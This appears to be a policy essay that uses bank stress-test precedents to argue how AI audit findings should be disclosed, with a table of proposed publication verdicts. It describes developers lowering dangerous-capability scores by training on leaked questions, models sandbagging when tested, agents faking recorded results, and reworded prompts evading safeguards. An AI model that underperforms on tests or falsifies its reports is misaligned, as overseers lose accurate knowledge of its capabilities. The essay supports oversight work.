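A bank that sees the stress test scenario in advance can game it, but usually only by changing its loans or buying protection. A developer that sees the test questions may only have to train its model on them. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the developer benefits from a low score.

Suppose a model can answer 80 of 200 questions about making a weapon, or 40 percent, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 35 percent. If 60 typical questions leak and the developer trains the model to fail them, it will still answer about 56 of the other 140, so its score will fall to 28 percent. That is below the threshold, although the model's underlying ability has not changed. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material, but report that companies have often declined to do so.

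A model may also deliberately do badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bank managers can tidy up their accounts before an examination, but a loan's performance does not depend on whether an examiner is reviewing it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that very sophisticated efforts by AI systems to undermine audits were at least a few months away. In July, OpenAI's agents faked some of their own recorded results in small experiments. Auditors who publish a score should therefore state how they checked for such behavior. But publishing every detail of the check could defeat it, because later models might learn about it in training.

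### Six hypothetical findings

Nobody has tried out the following verdicts on AI developers. They are inferences from the bank evidence, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Finding | Verdict | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold | Publish before release, or within 30 days if the company already uses it | Dangerous answers and methods |
| A score on a common test | Publish by name | Questions still in use |
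| An unpatched security flaw | Delay until the repair, with a limit of 90 days | Instructions for exploiting it, for longer if no repair exists |
| A weak internal process under repair | Delay for six months if an authority can enforce the repair; otherwise publish | Employees' names |
| A serious incident | Publish a short account within days and a full one within six months | Details that would help someone repeat it |
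| The test questions | Withhold while in use | Dangerous questions and answers, permanently |

The developer should not make the final decision about what to withhold. Lawfare warns that trade secret exceptions in transparency bills could let companies remove safety-critical information. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over what to withhold to arbitration.

Suppose an auditor finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that this crosses a threshold at which the developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards. The precedent is the 2009 stress test, in which naming weak banks worked well, in large part because the Treasury had promised to cover any capital shortfall. By analogy, the auditor should report publicly that the model crossed the threshold and describe the safeguards the developer has added. Developers might respond by testing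 less thoroughly, just as European supervisors had reason to avoid finding shortfalls that nobody had agreed to cover. The best answer to this serious objection is to let the auditor choose the test.

Annual bank stress tests are the precedent for publishing comparable AI scores with company names. Investors learned something from the stress test results, and Europe's detailed figures from 2011 proved more useful than its verdicts on the banks. An AI score should likewise come with the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the state of its safeguards. The Bank of England's climate exercise is a precedent for publishing only totals, which was sensible because the data were poor and the methods were new, as they are in AI testing. Until auditors give every developer the same test under the same conditions, they should publish the results without ranking the companies.

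Bank supervisors take special care with material that could help hackers, which is a precedent for caution with AI audit findings that describe an unpatched flaw. The OCC (2026) says examiners may sometimes accept redacted or summary documents even for their own records. There is no evidence on how well this works.

A closer example is from April 2026, when the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* explains that Anthropic gave the model to a small group of vetted companies for defensive use instead of releasing it. Anthropic still told the public that the model had found a way to read information in several web browsers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent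 Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*.

A deadline could expose users if the developer misses it, but without one the developer could leave the flaw unrepaired indefinitely. Some flaws may have no complete repair, because a reworded prompt can get past a safeguard that blocks the original. In that case, the auditor should announce at 90 days that the flaw exists, without explaining how to exploit it.

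Suppose a developer lets managers approve a release before the safety team has finished its review, and promises to change this. Before the 2026 changes, bank examiners would probably have treated this as a confidential matter requiring attention. The evidence for keeping such findings secret is weak, since nobody has measured how much secrecy increases candor, and Silicon Valley Bank failed with many confidential findings still open.

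The strongest argument against keeping an audit finding secret for six months is that published criticism of Citigroup's resolution plan caused no run, and the bank later fixed the problems. Illinois's 30-day limit for publishing audit reports, which applies from 2028, would also rule out that delay. Six months of secrecy is therefore defensible only if an authority has the finding and can enforce the repair. No American agency clearly has that role today, so for now the auditor should publish.

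The bank precedents for disclosing a serious AI incident are the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which took seven weeks, and the inspector general reports that the law requires within six months of a costly bank failure. Those reviews could not harm a bank that had already failed, but an AI developer will usually still be operating after an incident. The first account of the incident should therefore cover what happened and who may be affected, and the technical causes should come later.

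Publicity could also lead companies to hide incidents, just as it discouraged banks from applying for government loans in 1932. To limit this effect, developers could report near misses confidentially to an authority, which would publish the lessons without names. The law would have to distinguish near misses from incidents carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of a "critical" incident.

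The Federal Reserve now publishes its stress test models, but its older practice of keeping them secret is a better fit for AI audit questions, because training an AI system on leaked questions is easier than rearranging a bank's loans. Leitner and Williams's model also supports secrecy in some conditions, though it does not cover an AI system that can memorize the answers. In biology, the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous.

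Michelle Bowman's argument for publishing the stress test models also applies to AI audits, because outsiders cannot correct a secret test. Morgan Stanley found two mistakes in the Federal Reserve's models, and a developer might find mistakes in an auditor's questions. Auditors could publish their methods and any harmless questions they no longer use, and have a second auditor check the remaining questions. A developer that disputes its score could ask the second auditor to regrade the answers, without the developer seeing the questions.
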